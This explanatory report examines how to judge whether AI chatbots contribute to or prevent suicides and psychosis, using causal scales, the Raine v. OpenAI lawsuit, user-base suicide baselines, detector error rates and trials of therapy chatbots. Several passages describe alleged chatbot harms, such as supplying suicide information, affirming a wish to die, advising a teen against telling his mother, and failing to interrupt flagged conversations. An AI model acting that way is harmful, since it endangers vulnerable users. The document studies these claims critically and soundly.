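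Assessors using the Naranjo scale also don't agree reliably. The scale's developers reported a kappa of 0.64 to 0.71 on 63 cases, but when two reviewers applied it to 225 suspected liver injuries in Spain, they agreed in only 45% of cases, with a kappa of 0.17. Agreement rose to 72% with a questionnaire written specifically for liver injury. Manjhi and colleagues add that the Naranjo scale has not been validated in children, and several of the best-known chatbot cases involve children.

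The Spanish result suggests that a questionnaire designed for chatbot deaths could improve agreement, though it could not supply the missing facts. It would need to include questions about what the chatbot did.

### Four ways a chatbot might contribute

When a chatbot may have supplied dangerous information, an investigator can use the transcript to see what the person asked, what the model answered and when, and compare the answer with the coroner's findings. A match is strong evidence that the person used the answer, but weaker evidence that they would have lived without it. They might have found the same information elsewhere, or they might have given up looking or waited long enough for the crisis to pass. Search history and earlier suicide attempts can help investigators judge which was more likely, but neither is in the transcript.

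A chatbot might encourage suicide by presenting death as reasonable or by helping someone prepare for it. Investigators can read every word of the exchange in the transcript, which they can rarely do for a conversation between two people. The order of messages matters most. If someone wrote about wanting to live, received bleak replies and then began to plan, encouragement is a more plausible cause than if they had arrived with a settled plan. But language models tend to follow a user's lead, so the replies may have shaped the person's thinking or only repeated it. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, Charbel Habib says that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his 15-year-old son's ChatGPT sessions. He believes the conversations persuaded his son, who later died, that someone of his character was bound to suffer. A transcript can confirm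 the count and show who introduced the words, but it can't show what the boy would have believed without those conversations.

A transcript can show that a chatbot discouraged someone from confiding in others, for example when a user writes that they might tell their mother and the model advises against it. But we still don't know whether the user would have told her, or whether she could have helped. Relatives and friends can sometimes say whether the person had confided in them before and stopped. If the chatbot only took up the evenings that the person used to spend with friends, the transcript may contain no objectionable reply.

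The last pathway is failing to interrupt. The company's records can show whether its software detected the danger and whether it responded, such as by showing a crisis message, alerting a parent or ending the session. They can't show whether the person would have called a crisis line, or whether ending the session would have left them safer or just alone. For this pathway, the relevant comparison is with a better-designed chatbot rather than no chatbot, because without a chatbot there would usually have been no interruption either. The exception is when the user would otherwise have been talking to a person who would have stepped in.

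For all four, the transcript covers only the time the person spent typing. It doesn't show how their life would have gone without the chatbot, and they may have been telling friends something different.

### The causal dispute in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed the first suit of its kind against OpenAI that August, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

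The family's *First Amended Complaint* alleges all four pathways. It says that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, gave Adam instructions and confirmed details of his plan, affirmed his wish to die and offered to help write a farewell letter. It also alleges that his dependence on ChatGPT displaced his relationships with people. Finally, it says that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that nothing ended the conversations, notified his parents or required a handover to a human.

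In the complaint, the family blames design choices for this. The family says that until May 2024, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse such conversations. The company then replaced them with the Model Spec, its written rules for how its models should behave, which required the model to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and stay in the conversation. According to the complaint, OpenAI revised the rules in February 2025, removing self-harm from the list of disallowed content and instructing the model to "never change or quit the conversation". Adam's use allegedly rose from under an hour a day in December 2024 to nearly four hours by March. The family calls the design a "substantial factor" in his death, which need not be the only factor.

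In a November 2025 filing, OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but said the full chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause it, as Claims Journal (2025) reported. According to the filing, the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and he told it that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the original complaint quoted selected portions of chats that needed more context. OpenAI submitted the transcripts under seal, and reported in December 2025 that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed. Families were still pursuing claims against OpenAI in San Francisco as of KQED's report of 1 December 2026.

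The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. The family's complaint quotes Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, so neither side disputes his earlier suicidal thoughts. A chatbot that has directed someone to help 100 times can still give them a dangerous answer. The complaint also quotes OpenAI's statement, published the day the family sued, that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. That makes the alleged failures more credible, but it does not show whether they changed the outcome.

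On the Naranjo scale, OpenAI's account would score 2, or "possible", if an assessor accepted that Adam's earlier condition could explain his death by itself. The family's account could score 6, or "probable", if an assessor treated that condition as a vulnerability, ruled out other causes and counted his growing use of the chatbot as a dose effect. But worsening distress could also have increased his use, and an assessor who answered "do not know" on both other causes and dose would reach 3. The score therefore depends almost entirely on whether Adam's condition could explain his death by itself, which the two sides dispute.

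A fuller reading of the transcripts could narrow the dispute by helping to show what Adam wrote before and after each harmful reply, what he did after each suggestion to seek help, and whether his plans changed once he had the information. His medical records and people who knew him could show whether he was already deteriorating before his use of the chatbot grew. These questions can't be answered from the number each side cites, whether the 377 flags or the 100 directions to seek help.

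### The probability of causation

When an individual case can't be resolved from its own facts, courts and epidemiologists sometimes turn to group data. If a product raises the risk of an event, the share of users' events that is excess gives the probability that any one of them was due to the product:

probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

RR is the relative risk. Suppose that 20 deaths by suicide would occur among a group of users in a year without the chatbot. If the relative risk is 1.2, there are 24 deaths, of which four are excess:

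(1.2 − 1) / 1.2 = 4 / 24 ≈ 17%

If the relative risk is 3, there are 60 deaths, of which 40 are excess:

(3 − 1) / 3 = 40 / 60 ≈ 67%

Both relative risks are invented.

American civil courts generally ask whether the defendant's product more likely than not caused the harm, meaning a probability above 50%. The formula gives exactly 50% when the relative risk is 2, so lawyers often treat a doubled risk as the threshold. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* quotes an early example, *Cook v. United States* (1982), in which a court applied this reasoning to people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a swine flu vaccine. *Law and Epidemiological Evidence* (Laleng and Feeny, 2021) explains that Britain's Supreme Court discussed a similar test in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* but did not decide the case on that basis, and that the judges differed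 in their views of the test.

Because the formula counts only the net excess, it can understate how many deaths the product caused. In the opening example, the chatbot caused five of the 22 deaths and averted three others. The formula gives 2 / 22, or 9%, but the true share is 5 / 22, or 23%. The formula can also miss deaths that a chatbot hastened. If a chatbot led ten people to die this year who would otherwise have died next year, a study covering both years would find no excess, even though each of the ten lost a year of life.

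An average can also hide a vulnerable group. Suppose that 18 of the 20 expected deaths are among people whom the chatbot does not affect, and two are among people whose risk it triples. The two deaths become six, which raises the total to 24 and gives an overall relative risk of 1.2. The formula then gives a 17% probability that the chatbot caused any particular death, when the true probability is 67% for someone in the vulnerable group and zero for everyone else. A court that required a relative risk above 2 for users as a whole would reject every claim, including those over the four deaths the chatbot caused.

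The epidemiologist Sander Greenland has raised objections of this kind. Schachtman Law calls them speculative and argues that the person making the claim has to prove it. The blog says that if there is serious evidence of a vulnerable group, researchers can study that group and apply the formula to its relative risk. That is reasonable when the group is easy to identify and large enough to study, but chatbot users who are vulnerable to suicide may be hard to identify and too few to study.

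Manjhi and colleagues describe methods that start with a probability from population data and update it with the details of the case. With a relative risk of 1.2, the odds that the chatbot caused a given death start at 1 to 5. If the transcript contains a pattern of replies that is five times as common in deaths a chatbot caused as in other deaths, the odds become 1 to 1, or 50%. The factor of five is invented, and nobody can estimate the real one from lawsuits alone. Researchers would also need transcripts from users who died for unrelated reasons and from suicidal users who lived. If many of the survivors had received the same replies, the replies would be weaker evidence that the chatbot caused a death than they appear in a court filing.

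### Whether suicide is too unpredictable to assign blame

Some people doubt that anyone can judge these cases with confidence, because suicide is so hard to predict. Even in a group whose risk is far above average, say one death a year among every 200 people, clinicians who know them well cannot reliably say who will die. They argue that if an expert with a full history could not have predicted a person's death, nobody can look back and say that the person would have lived had a chatbot answered differently.

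The usual answer is that a cause need not be predictable or act alone. In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) describe a sufficient cause as a set of component causes that together produce an outcome. For one death, the set might include depression, a recent loss, a sleepless night and a chatbot's reply. If the set could not have produced the death without the reply, and no other set would have done so, then the reply was a cause of the death, and so was the depression. The strength of one component also depends on how common the others are. The same reply might cause almost no deaths among contented adults but far more among isolated teenagers who are already suicidal.

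The law's basic test works similarly. *Scientific Evidence of Factual Causation* (Gold, Green and Sanders, 2016) explains that a factual cause must be necessary to the outcome but need not be sufficient. In its example, a couple decide to have a child, who becomes a pilot and crashes a plane twenty years later. The couple's decision is a factual cause of a passenger's injuries, but nobody would blame them. Courts therefore need further rules to decide which causes carry liability, and a regulator that finds a chatbot contributed to a death still has to ask whether a reasonable design would have prevented it.

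The reply refutes the claim that earlier suicidal thoughts rule out a role for the chatbot, but it does not show that the chatbot had one. Because suicide is hard to predict, both sides have good reason to be modest about any single case. For example, the uncertainty about whether Adam Raine would have lived without ChatGPT also means that OpenAI cannot be sure he would have died anyway.

A lab or regulator can often act without resolving that uncertainty. A company with many millions of users can be certain that some of them are in danger of suicide on any given day, even though it can't tell which ones will die. It can correct a model that gives them dangerous information or talks them out of telling a parent, even if nobody establishes whether those replies caused a particular death.

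## Counting the deaths expected without any effect

When hundreds of millions of people use a product, many of them will die by suicide every year even if the product affects nobody's risk. The expected number of deaths is the number of users multiplied by an annual suicide rate, and most of the difficulty is in choosing the right rate.

WHO's *Suicide worldwide in 2021* estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide that year. According to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025), this was 8.9 deaths per 100,000 people after adjusting for age, slightly below the 9.0 of 2019. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If they died by suicide at a rate of 9 per 100,000:

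expected deaths = 800,000,000 × (9 / 100,000) = 72,000 a year ≈ 1,400 a week

OpenAI now counts more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report that cites Bloomberg. At the same rate, 108,000 of them would be expected to die each year, or about 2,100 a week. The expected number of deaths rose by half in just over a year only because more people use ChatGPT.

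These are deaths among people who had used ChatGPT within about a week of dying. Counting everyone who had used it in the past year would give a larger number, so anyone who reports deaths "among users" should say how recent the use was.

WHO's suicide estimates stop at 2021, and its page for *World Suicide Prevention Day 2026* still lists them as a key publication. Because they predate ChatGPT, they make a good baseline but can't show whether chatbots have changed the number of suicides since.

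### Sam Altman's 1,500 a week

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a similar number on The Tucker Carlson Show on 10 September 2025. He started with 15,000 suicides a week worldwide, estimated that about 10% of the world uses ChatGPT, and arrived at 1,500 people a week, "assuming this is right" (The Singju Post, *Transcript of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s interview on The Tucker Carlson Show*). WHO's annual total is equivalent to about 14,000 a week, which would have given him 1,400.

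Altman's number and the one calculated above are both roughly a tenth of the world's suicides, because roughly a tenth of the world's people use ChatGPT. Their close match therefore doesn't confirm either number. Altman did not cite any count of users who had died.

He then said, "They probably talked about it." The arithmetic doesn't support that, since it would give the same 1,500 if all of those people had used ChatGPT only for homework. ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned* nevertheless reported that as many as 1,500 people a week may be discussing suicide with ChatGPT before they die. Others have treated the number as ChatGPT's death toll. Marketing Magazine's *How Many Suicides Because Of ChatGPT?* objects that it is only an extrapolation and not evidence that ChatGPT caused any of the deaths.

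Altman also said that ChatGPT probably hadn't saved these people's lives. That is true by definition, because the 1,500 includes only people who died. It leaves out anyone who decided against suicide after talking to ChatGPT, so it can't show how often that happens either.

### Why a large count proves little and a small effect stays hidden

If journalists and lawyers documented 1,000 suicides among ChatGPT users in one year, the list would be horrifying to read, but it would equal only 1.4% of the 72,000 suicides expected if ChatGPT had no effect. The number of documented deaths would not show that ChatGPT contributed to any of them, although the transcripts might show that it contributed to some.

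An effect too small to notice can still matter. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by 1%, about 720 more people would die each year, equal to about 0.1% of the world's suicides.

A small increase in risk would not show up in national statistics. In a country with 10,000 suicides a year, where a tenth of the people who die had been using ChatGPT, a 1% increase in users' risk would add ten deaths to the 1,000 expected among them. Chance alone commonly moves the national total by about 100 in either direction, roughly the square root of 10,000. ChatGPT would have to raise its users' risk by 20% to add 200 deaths, enough to stand out from chance. If half of those who died had been users, a 4% increase would be enough.

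Even those increases would be hard to detect, because suicide rates change for many other reasons. Human Progress' *Global suicide rate dropped significantly between 2000 and 2021* quotes WHO's finding that the global rate fell by 35% over that period, while the rate in the Americas rose by 17%. The global decline averaged about 2% a year, so even if everyone in the world used ChatGPT, the 1% effect in the example would be half the size of an average year's change.

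So a flat or rising national suicide rate is weak evidence about whether chatbots are safe. National statistics also would not show the effect if chatbots were preventing 720 deaths a year.

### How the comparison group changes the answer

The rate of 8.9 per 100,000 is age-standardised. Statisticians apply each country's death rates at each age to one fixed mix of ages, so that they can compare an old population with a young one. That is the wrong mix for predicting deaths among the people who actually use a product. For that, an investigator divides the users into groups and adds up the deaths expected in each:

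expected deaths = sum over all groups of (users in the group × suicide rate in the group)

Age makes a large difference because the world rate includes young children, who very rarely die by suicide and seldom use ChatGPT. WHO reports that 56% of suicides occur before the age of 50. About half of the world's people are between 15 and 49, and about a quarter are 50 or older. These figures imply a rate of roughly 10 per 100,000 in the younger group and 16 in the older one. If 85% of ChatGPT's users were in the younger group and the rest in the older one, the expected number of deaths would rise from 72,000 to about 87,000.

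Country matters even more. *Suicide Prevention*, from WHO's regional office for the Americas (PAHO), gives 2021 suicide rates of 13.5 per 100,000 people for North America and 5.1 for the Andean countries. UN News (2025) reports 11.5 for Africa and 4.0 for the Eastern Mediterranean. Region names can also mislead. Our World in Data's *Suicide rate, 2000 to 2021* (2024) gives 11.0 for North America, apparently because it counts more countries as part of the region.

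In the next table, we assume an investigator finds that 90,000 of the 800 million users died by suicide in a year. The 90,000 is invented, and we roughly calculated the rate for people aged 15 and over from WHO's total.

| Comparison group | Rate per 100,000 | Expected deaths | Observed ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, age-standardised | 9 | 72,000 | 1.25 |
| World, aged 15 and over | 12 | 96,000 | 0.94 |
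| North America | 13.5 | 108,000 | 0.83 |
| Andean countries | 5.1 | 40,800 | 2.21 |

Epidemiologists call the last column the standardised mortality ratio. Depending on the comparison group, the same 90,000 deaths could suggest that ChatGPT raises the risk by a quarter, lowers it slightly or more than doubles it. None of these four groups matches ChatGPT's users, who live all over the world. OpenAI could best build a group that does, because it knows roughly where its users are and already estimates which are under 18.

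Mental health is harder to adjust for. As in the opening example, the general population's suicide rate is too low for people who seek comfort from a chatbot, and using it can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that 80 million ChatGPT users confide in it and 20,000 of them die by suicide in a year. At the general population's rate of 9 per 100,000, an investigator would expect 7,200 deaths and conclude that the risk had nearly tripled. But if equally distressed non-users die by suicide at a rate of 27 per 100,000, the expected number is 21,600, and users are dying slightly less often than expected. The 80 million, the 20,000 and the 27 are invented, and nobody has published the real figures.

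The investigator also has to compare users with non-users who were equally depressed before the users started confiding in the chatbot. If the chatbot made someone's depression worse, comparing that person with non-users who are equally depressed now would hide part of the harm. Few datasets record how depressed users were before they started.

Other adjustments lower the expected number of deaths. People who are homeless or too ill to use a phone have a high risk of suicide and probably use chatbots less than most. Leaving them in the comparison group would make chatbots look safer than they are.

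### What OpenAI has counted

OpenAI can't see most deaths among its users, but it can look for signs of danger in what they type. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which OpenAI published on 27 October 2025, estimates how common those signs are. The last column applies OpenAI's percentages to 800 million weekly users.

| Sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
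|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1,200,000 |
| Possible signs of emergencies related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1,200,000 |

For suicide, the share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and thoughts of suicide. The rows can't be added because one person may be counted in several of them in the same week.

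OpenAI called this an initial analysis and warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved and its users' behaviour changed. It added that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly affect the results, and that its future figures might not be comparable with these.

OpenAI has since said more about its safeguards, but its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, and *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), from May, contain no new estimates of these percentages. In October 2026, the company released its first report on teenage users. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account based on Reuters, says that teenagers averaged less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch. This account mentions no rate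 of suicidal conversations.

If the 2025 percentages still held for 1.2 billion users, 1.8 million people a week would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 840,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. But people who joined later may differ from earlier users, and people may talk differently to newer models.

Very few of the people who show these signs die by suicide soon afterwards. In a given week, about 1.2 million users show explicit signs, and roughly 1,400 users would be expected to die by suicide. Even if all 1,400 had shown explicit signs that week, they would be only about one in 860 of the users who did. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* suggests that there may be more than 20 suicide attempts for each adult death by suicide, which would mean at least 28,000 attempts a week among 800 million users.

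We also can't tell from OpenAI's percentages whether Altman was right that the people who died had probably talked about it. If people about to die were no more likely than anyone else to show explicit signs, only about two of the 1,400 would have done so. The real number is surely much higher, but finding it would require matching accounts with death records.

### Why many warnings are false

OpenAI finds these conversations with automated detection. Because the sign is so rare, even a very accurate detector can be wrong about most of the conversations it flags. A detector's accuracy depends on its sensitivity, which is the share of people at risk whom it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of everyone else whom it does not flag.

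Take a million users, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500, really are expressing suicidal planning or intent. A detector with 90% sensitivity flags 1,350 of them. The other 998,500 users are in no such danger, but at 99% specificity it wrongly flags 1% of them:

share of flags that are correct = 1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%

| Per million users | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| At risk and flagged | 1,350 | 1,350 |
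| At risk and missed | 150 | 150 |
| Flagged in error | 9,985 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 12% | 57% |

Engineers call the bottom row precision. Specificity would have to reach about 99.985% for nine flags in ten to be correct. These accuracies are invented, because OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rates with the estimates. OpenAI did say in a footnote that catching a useful share of dangerous conversations means tolerating some false positives.

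A second check on the flagged conversations could remove most of the false flags. If it also had 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and its errors were independent of the first check's, it would keep 1,215 of the 1,350 correct flags and only about 100 of the 9,985 false ones. About 92% of the remaining flags would be correct, though the two checks together would miss 19% of the people at risk. In reality, the errors would not be independent, because both checks could wrongly flag a song lyric about wanting to die or a novelist's dialogue.

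A false flag does little harm if it only leads OpenAI to show someone a crisis line. But in the Carlson interview, Altman suggested contacting the authorities when a young person talks seriously about suicide and OpenAI can't reach the parents. At 99% specificity, the detector would wrongly flag about eight million of 800 million users every week, so OpenAI couldn't rely on it alone to decide whom to report to the police.

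The errors also affect the 0.15% itself. Suppose a detector flags 0.15% of users and the company publishes that percentage without correcting it. Epidemiologists can estimate the true share from the flagged share:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity flags 0.15% of users, the true share at risk is only 0.056%, because most of the flags are false. If the detector made no false flags but missed half of the people at risk, the true share would be 0.3%. A detector with 99.85% specificity would flag 0.15% of users even if nobody was suicidal. OpenAI does not say in its post whether it corrected for these errors, so its estimate could be much too high or much too low.

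Missed cases are harder to find than false alarms, because nobody reviews a conversation that the detector did not flag. OpenAI explained in its May 2026 post that signs of danger may be spread over several conversations, each of which looks harmless on its own. It has begun to keep short, temporary notes about earlier warning signs so that the model can connect them. If OpenAI also used these notes to count users at risk, its estimate could rise even if users' messages had not changed.

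Outsiders can test for missed cases by pretending to be in danger. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), from Common Sense Media, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account. No parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that a link can take several hours to start working and that most of the tests had probably ended by then, ifeng.com (凤凰网) reported. Common Sense said that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced alerts.

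Those tests measured whether an alert reached a parent, so they can't show whether the software failed to detect the danger or detected it and sent nothing. A company that wants few false alarms might wait for a pattern to build up over weeks before sending an alert. That delay would endanger teenagers whose crisis comes in a single evening.

### Why weekly rates don't match yearly surveys

About 5% of adults in the United States say in surveys that they seriously considered suicide in the past year. OpenAI's 0.15% covers a different length of time, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show that ChatGPT's users are 33 times less likely to be suicidal.

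Converting the weekly figure into a yearly one requires knowing how often the same people reappear. In a simplified case where a fixed group of users all open ChatGPT every week, the yearly figure would be 0.15% if the same people showed signs of suicidal intent every week, and 52 × 0.15%, or 7.8%, if different people did each week. If each person showed signs in four weeks of the year, it would be about 2%. OpenAI could calculate the real figure from its logs, but it has published only the weekly one.

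Real users don't all open ChatGPT every week, so weekly figures give more weight to frequent users. Someone who opens it every day is in every weekly count, while someone who opens it once a month is in about a quarter of them. If people use ChatGPT more when they feel worse, the weekly share will be higher than if each user were counted in a randomly chosen week.

Survey researchers also ask every respondent directly about suicidal thoughts, while OpenAI looks for explicit signs of planning or intent in what people type. Most people who think about suicide don't have a plan, and many would never mention it to a chatbot. For a fair comparison, researchers could ask a random sample of users and similar non-users the same questions about the same period.

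### The expected number of new psychoses

Counting new cases of psychosis involves the same problems. International studies suggest that very roughly 25 people in every 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year, with large differences between places. For 800 million users:

expected new cases = 800,000,000 × (25 / 100,000) = 200,000 a year ≈ 3,800 a week

OpenAI's estimate of 560,000 users a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania is almost 150 times as high, but that doesn't mean ChatGPT is causing an epidemic. The 3,800 are people who become ill for the first time. OpenAI's estimate also includes people who have been ill for years, people with mania and an unknown number of false positives, and it can count the same person again every week. Schizophrenia alone affects about one person in 300, or about 2.7 million in a population of 800 million. OpenAI's estimate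 is lower, but this doesn't show that ChatGPT protects anyone, because many people with schizophrenia have no visible symptoms in a given week.

A fairly large effect could also go unnoticed in hospitals. If chatbots raised their users' risk of psychosis by 10%, there would be 20,000 extra cases a year among 800 million users. But a hospital that treated 100 new patients a year, 30 of them chatbot users, would see only about three extra cases. Its psychiatrists could not detect an increase that small by counting patients, though they might notice an unusual pattern in what the patients believed or how their delusions developed.

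The general rate is probably too low for chatbot users. Psychosis most often begins in the late teens and twenties, and young adults are the heaviest users of chatbots. Many people will therefore develop psychosis soon after they start using a chatbot, even if the two are unrelated.

The illness can also come before the heavy use. Psychosis often develops over months in which a person sleeps less, avoids friends and becomes absorbed in a new idea. Someone in that state may start talking to a chatbot for hours every night and receive a diagnosis only months later. To tell whether the chatbot use came first, investigators need to know when the earliest symptoms appeared, and relatives often recognize those symptoms only in hindsight.

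## Measuring benefit with user accounts and controlled trials

Even an exact count of deaths among chatbot users would not show how much other users benefit. To measure that, some researchers ask users whether a chatbot helped. Others randomly assign people to use one or go without, then compare how they feel afterwards. Surveys are common but hard to interpret. Trials provide better evidence, but only about the products, people and time periods the researchers chose.

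### What users say

In *Assessing the Topics and Motivating Factors Behind Human-Social Chatbot Interactions*, 59 users of the companion app Replika explained why they had started talking to it. About a quarter wanted relief from loneliness, including a 22-year-old man who was alone in hospital. Five wanted help with problems such as anxiety, depression or phobias. A 57-year-old woman wrote, "I needed help with panic attacks." Accounts like hers are good evidence of what people want from a chatbot, but they don't show whether symptoms such as panic attacks became less frequent.

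Some users make the much stronger claim that a chatbot kept them alive. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty of them, or 3%, said it had stopped them from attempting suicide. One called it "solely responsible for me not taking my own life" on at least one occasion.

The survey's results can't be scaled up to Replika's almost 25 million users to conclude that the app had prevented 750,000 suicides, mainly because of who answered it. In late 2021 the team emailed a random selection of people from the app's user list. Participants had to be students aged 18 or over who had used Replika for more than a month. The survey therefore left out anyone who tried the app in a crisis, found it useless or upsetting and deleted it a week later. It also left out anyone who had died.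 The survey took 40 to 60 minutes and paid a $20 gift card, and people who were fond of the app were probably more willing to finish it. Maples and colleagues themselves warn of selection bias.

The 30 students brought up suicide unprompted. Others may have had the same experience and not mentioned it, so 3% could be too low. But without a standard question, nobody knows how many of the 1,006 had ever been suicidal, how close the 30 came to an attempt, or how many students felt worse after talking to Replika. The paper is also inconsistent about what Replika did. In the abstract, it "halted their suicidal ideation", while in the results it stopped attempts. These are different claims, because most people who have suicidal thoughts never attempt suicide.

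By a rough calculation, the figure is far higher than the number of lives saved. At a suicide rate of 14 per 100,000 a year, a group of 1,006 people would have about one suicide every seven years. Lonely students may face several times that risk, but not the 200 times needed for 30 of them to die in one year. If there are more than 20 attempts for each death, as WHO suggests, preventing 30 attempts would avert one or two deaths at most.

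The survey shows that some users sincerely believe Replika prevented a suicide attempt, and enough of them volunteered this to justify a proper study. Their accounts, like the reports of harm, still need checking. The users were also describing the 2021 version of Replika, which combined an early language model with scripts written by clinical psychologists and referred users to crisis lines when they typed certain words.

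### Why self-reports mislead in both directions

People usually turn to a chatbot when they feel worst, and most bad weeks pass with or without help. Someone who felt desperate on Sunday, talked to ChatGPT and felt better by Wednesday will naturally credit the conversation. Many of the young people who called chatbots helpful in McBain and colleagues' survey may have been in this position.

People can also value support that does not relieve their symptoms. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 977 distressed university students in Israel to a mental health chatbot called Kai, weekly group therapy or a waitlist (*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*, 2026). After 12 weeks, 91% of the students in group therapy called the sessions helpful, but the group's average anxiety had risen from 7.5 to 8.7 on a 21-point questionnaire,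 just as it had on the waitlist.

The same trial shows how people can fail to notice a benefit. The average depression score in group therapy barely changed, from 8.2 to 7.9, so a typical member could have accurately reported being no less depressed than before. Meanwhile, the waitlist's average rose from 7.9 to 8.9. The therapy had apparently kept its members from becoming more depressed, a benefit they couldn't see. Surveys of current users can also miss benefits because people who got the help they needed may have stopped using the product.

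### Regression to the mean in a pilot without a control group

Symptom questionnaires avoid some of these problems because their questions are about sleep, appetite and mood rather than the product. Most trials measure depression with the PHQ-9, which has nine questions about the past two weeks and gives a score from 0 to 27. Researchers commonly treat 10 or more as a sign of at least moderate depression.

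Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 American adults who used Ash, a mental health chatbot built by the company Slingshot AI. All of them initially scored at least 10 for depression or anxiety. After ten weeks, their average depression score had fallen from 15.5 by very roughly four or five points. This is a Cohen's d of 0.93, meaning that the drop was 0.93 times the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. By convention, 0.8 counts as large, but the pilot had no control group.

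Without one, part of the drop could be a statistical effect called regression to the mean. A person's score on any given day reflects both their usual level and how good or bad the past fortnight happened to be. Researchers who admit only people with high scores will catch many of them in an unusually bad fortnight. By the next questionnaire the bad spell has passed for most, and the average falls even if nobody's usual level has changed. If the selected group averages x, the population it came from averages m, and r is the correlation between people's scores at the two times:

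expected later score = m + r × (x − m)

Suppose that everyone who answered the advertisement for Ash averaged 11 and that r is 0.7:

expected later score = 11 + 0.7 × (15.5 − 11) ≈ 14.2

That is a fall of about 1.3 points, or a d of nearly 0.3, with no treatment. If r were 0.5, the d would be about 0.45, half of what the pilot found. The 11 and both correlations are invented.

Some participants would also have recovered anyway, or improved because they expected to. The analysis included only people who completed at least one later questionnaire, so it left out those who quit straight away. Hull and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot make strong causal claims, but point out that their result exceeds the usual placebo effect of digital treatments (0.28) and the usual rate of spontaneous recovery from depression (12.5%). This makes it more plausible that Ash helped, but those benchmarks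 come from other groups of people, and the effects of expectation, spontaneous recovery and dropout can add up. All five authors had worked for Slingshot, held shares in it or received research money from it.

The pilot gives another reason to be cautious about self-reports. The researchers classed 57% of participants as non-responders, based on how their symptoms and social lives changed. Yet fewer than 5% of those who answered at six weeks said they had made no progress towards their goals.

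Unlike the Ash pilot, a small British trial of Wysa, a mental health chatbot, had a control group. In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention*, researchers randomly assigned 76 people waiting for therapy on the National Health Service to Wysa or the control group. Thirty people dropped out. Among the other 46, depression scores fell by 2.6 points in both groups over 12 weeks. Without the control group, Wysa would have appeared to work. But the trial was too small to show that it doesn't work, because the results are compatible with a difference of about three points in either direction.

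### Randomized trials of therapy products

With random assignment, regression to the mean affects both groups equally, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's change from the other's. The result depends heavily on what the comparison group received.

Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College ran the first trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot, Therabot. According to *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (2025), they used Meta advertisements to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot and put the others on a waitlist. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reported that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression.

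That 51% is a before-and-after figure. After eight weeks, depression scores had dropped by 7.9 points in the Therabot group and by 4.2 points on the waitlist, so about half of the improvement would probably have happened without Therabot. The remaining 3.7 points (a d of about 0.9) is a large effect. But comparisons with a waitlist tend to overstate a treatment's benefit, because people on a waitlist know they have received nothing and may feel let down or delay looking for other help.

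Shoshani and colleagues had more than four times as many participants as the Therabot trial and added a tougher comparison, group therapy. After 12 weeks, Kai's users scored 1.9 points lower than the waitlist for depression and 2.1 points lower for anxiety. They also did clearly better than group therapy on anxiety, but not on depression. Kai's users improved by only 0.9 points on each scale, and the rest of their advantage over the waitlist arose because the waitlist got worse. Regression to the mean would normally make a waitlist improve, so something, perhaps exams, may have made those months harder for all the students. A before-and-after study would have understated Kai's benefit and overstated Therabot's roughly twofold.

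By three months after the programme ended, 36% of the students had dropped out. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* describes similar findings from a trial of 995 students by the same team, with the same three groups and length. The two papers may well describe many of the same students, so it would be a mistake to count them as independent confirmation.

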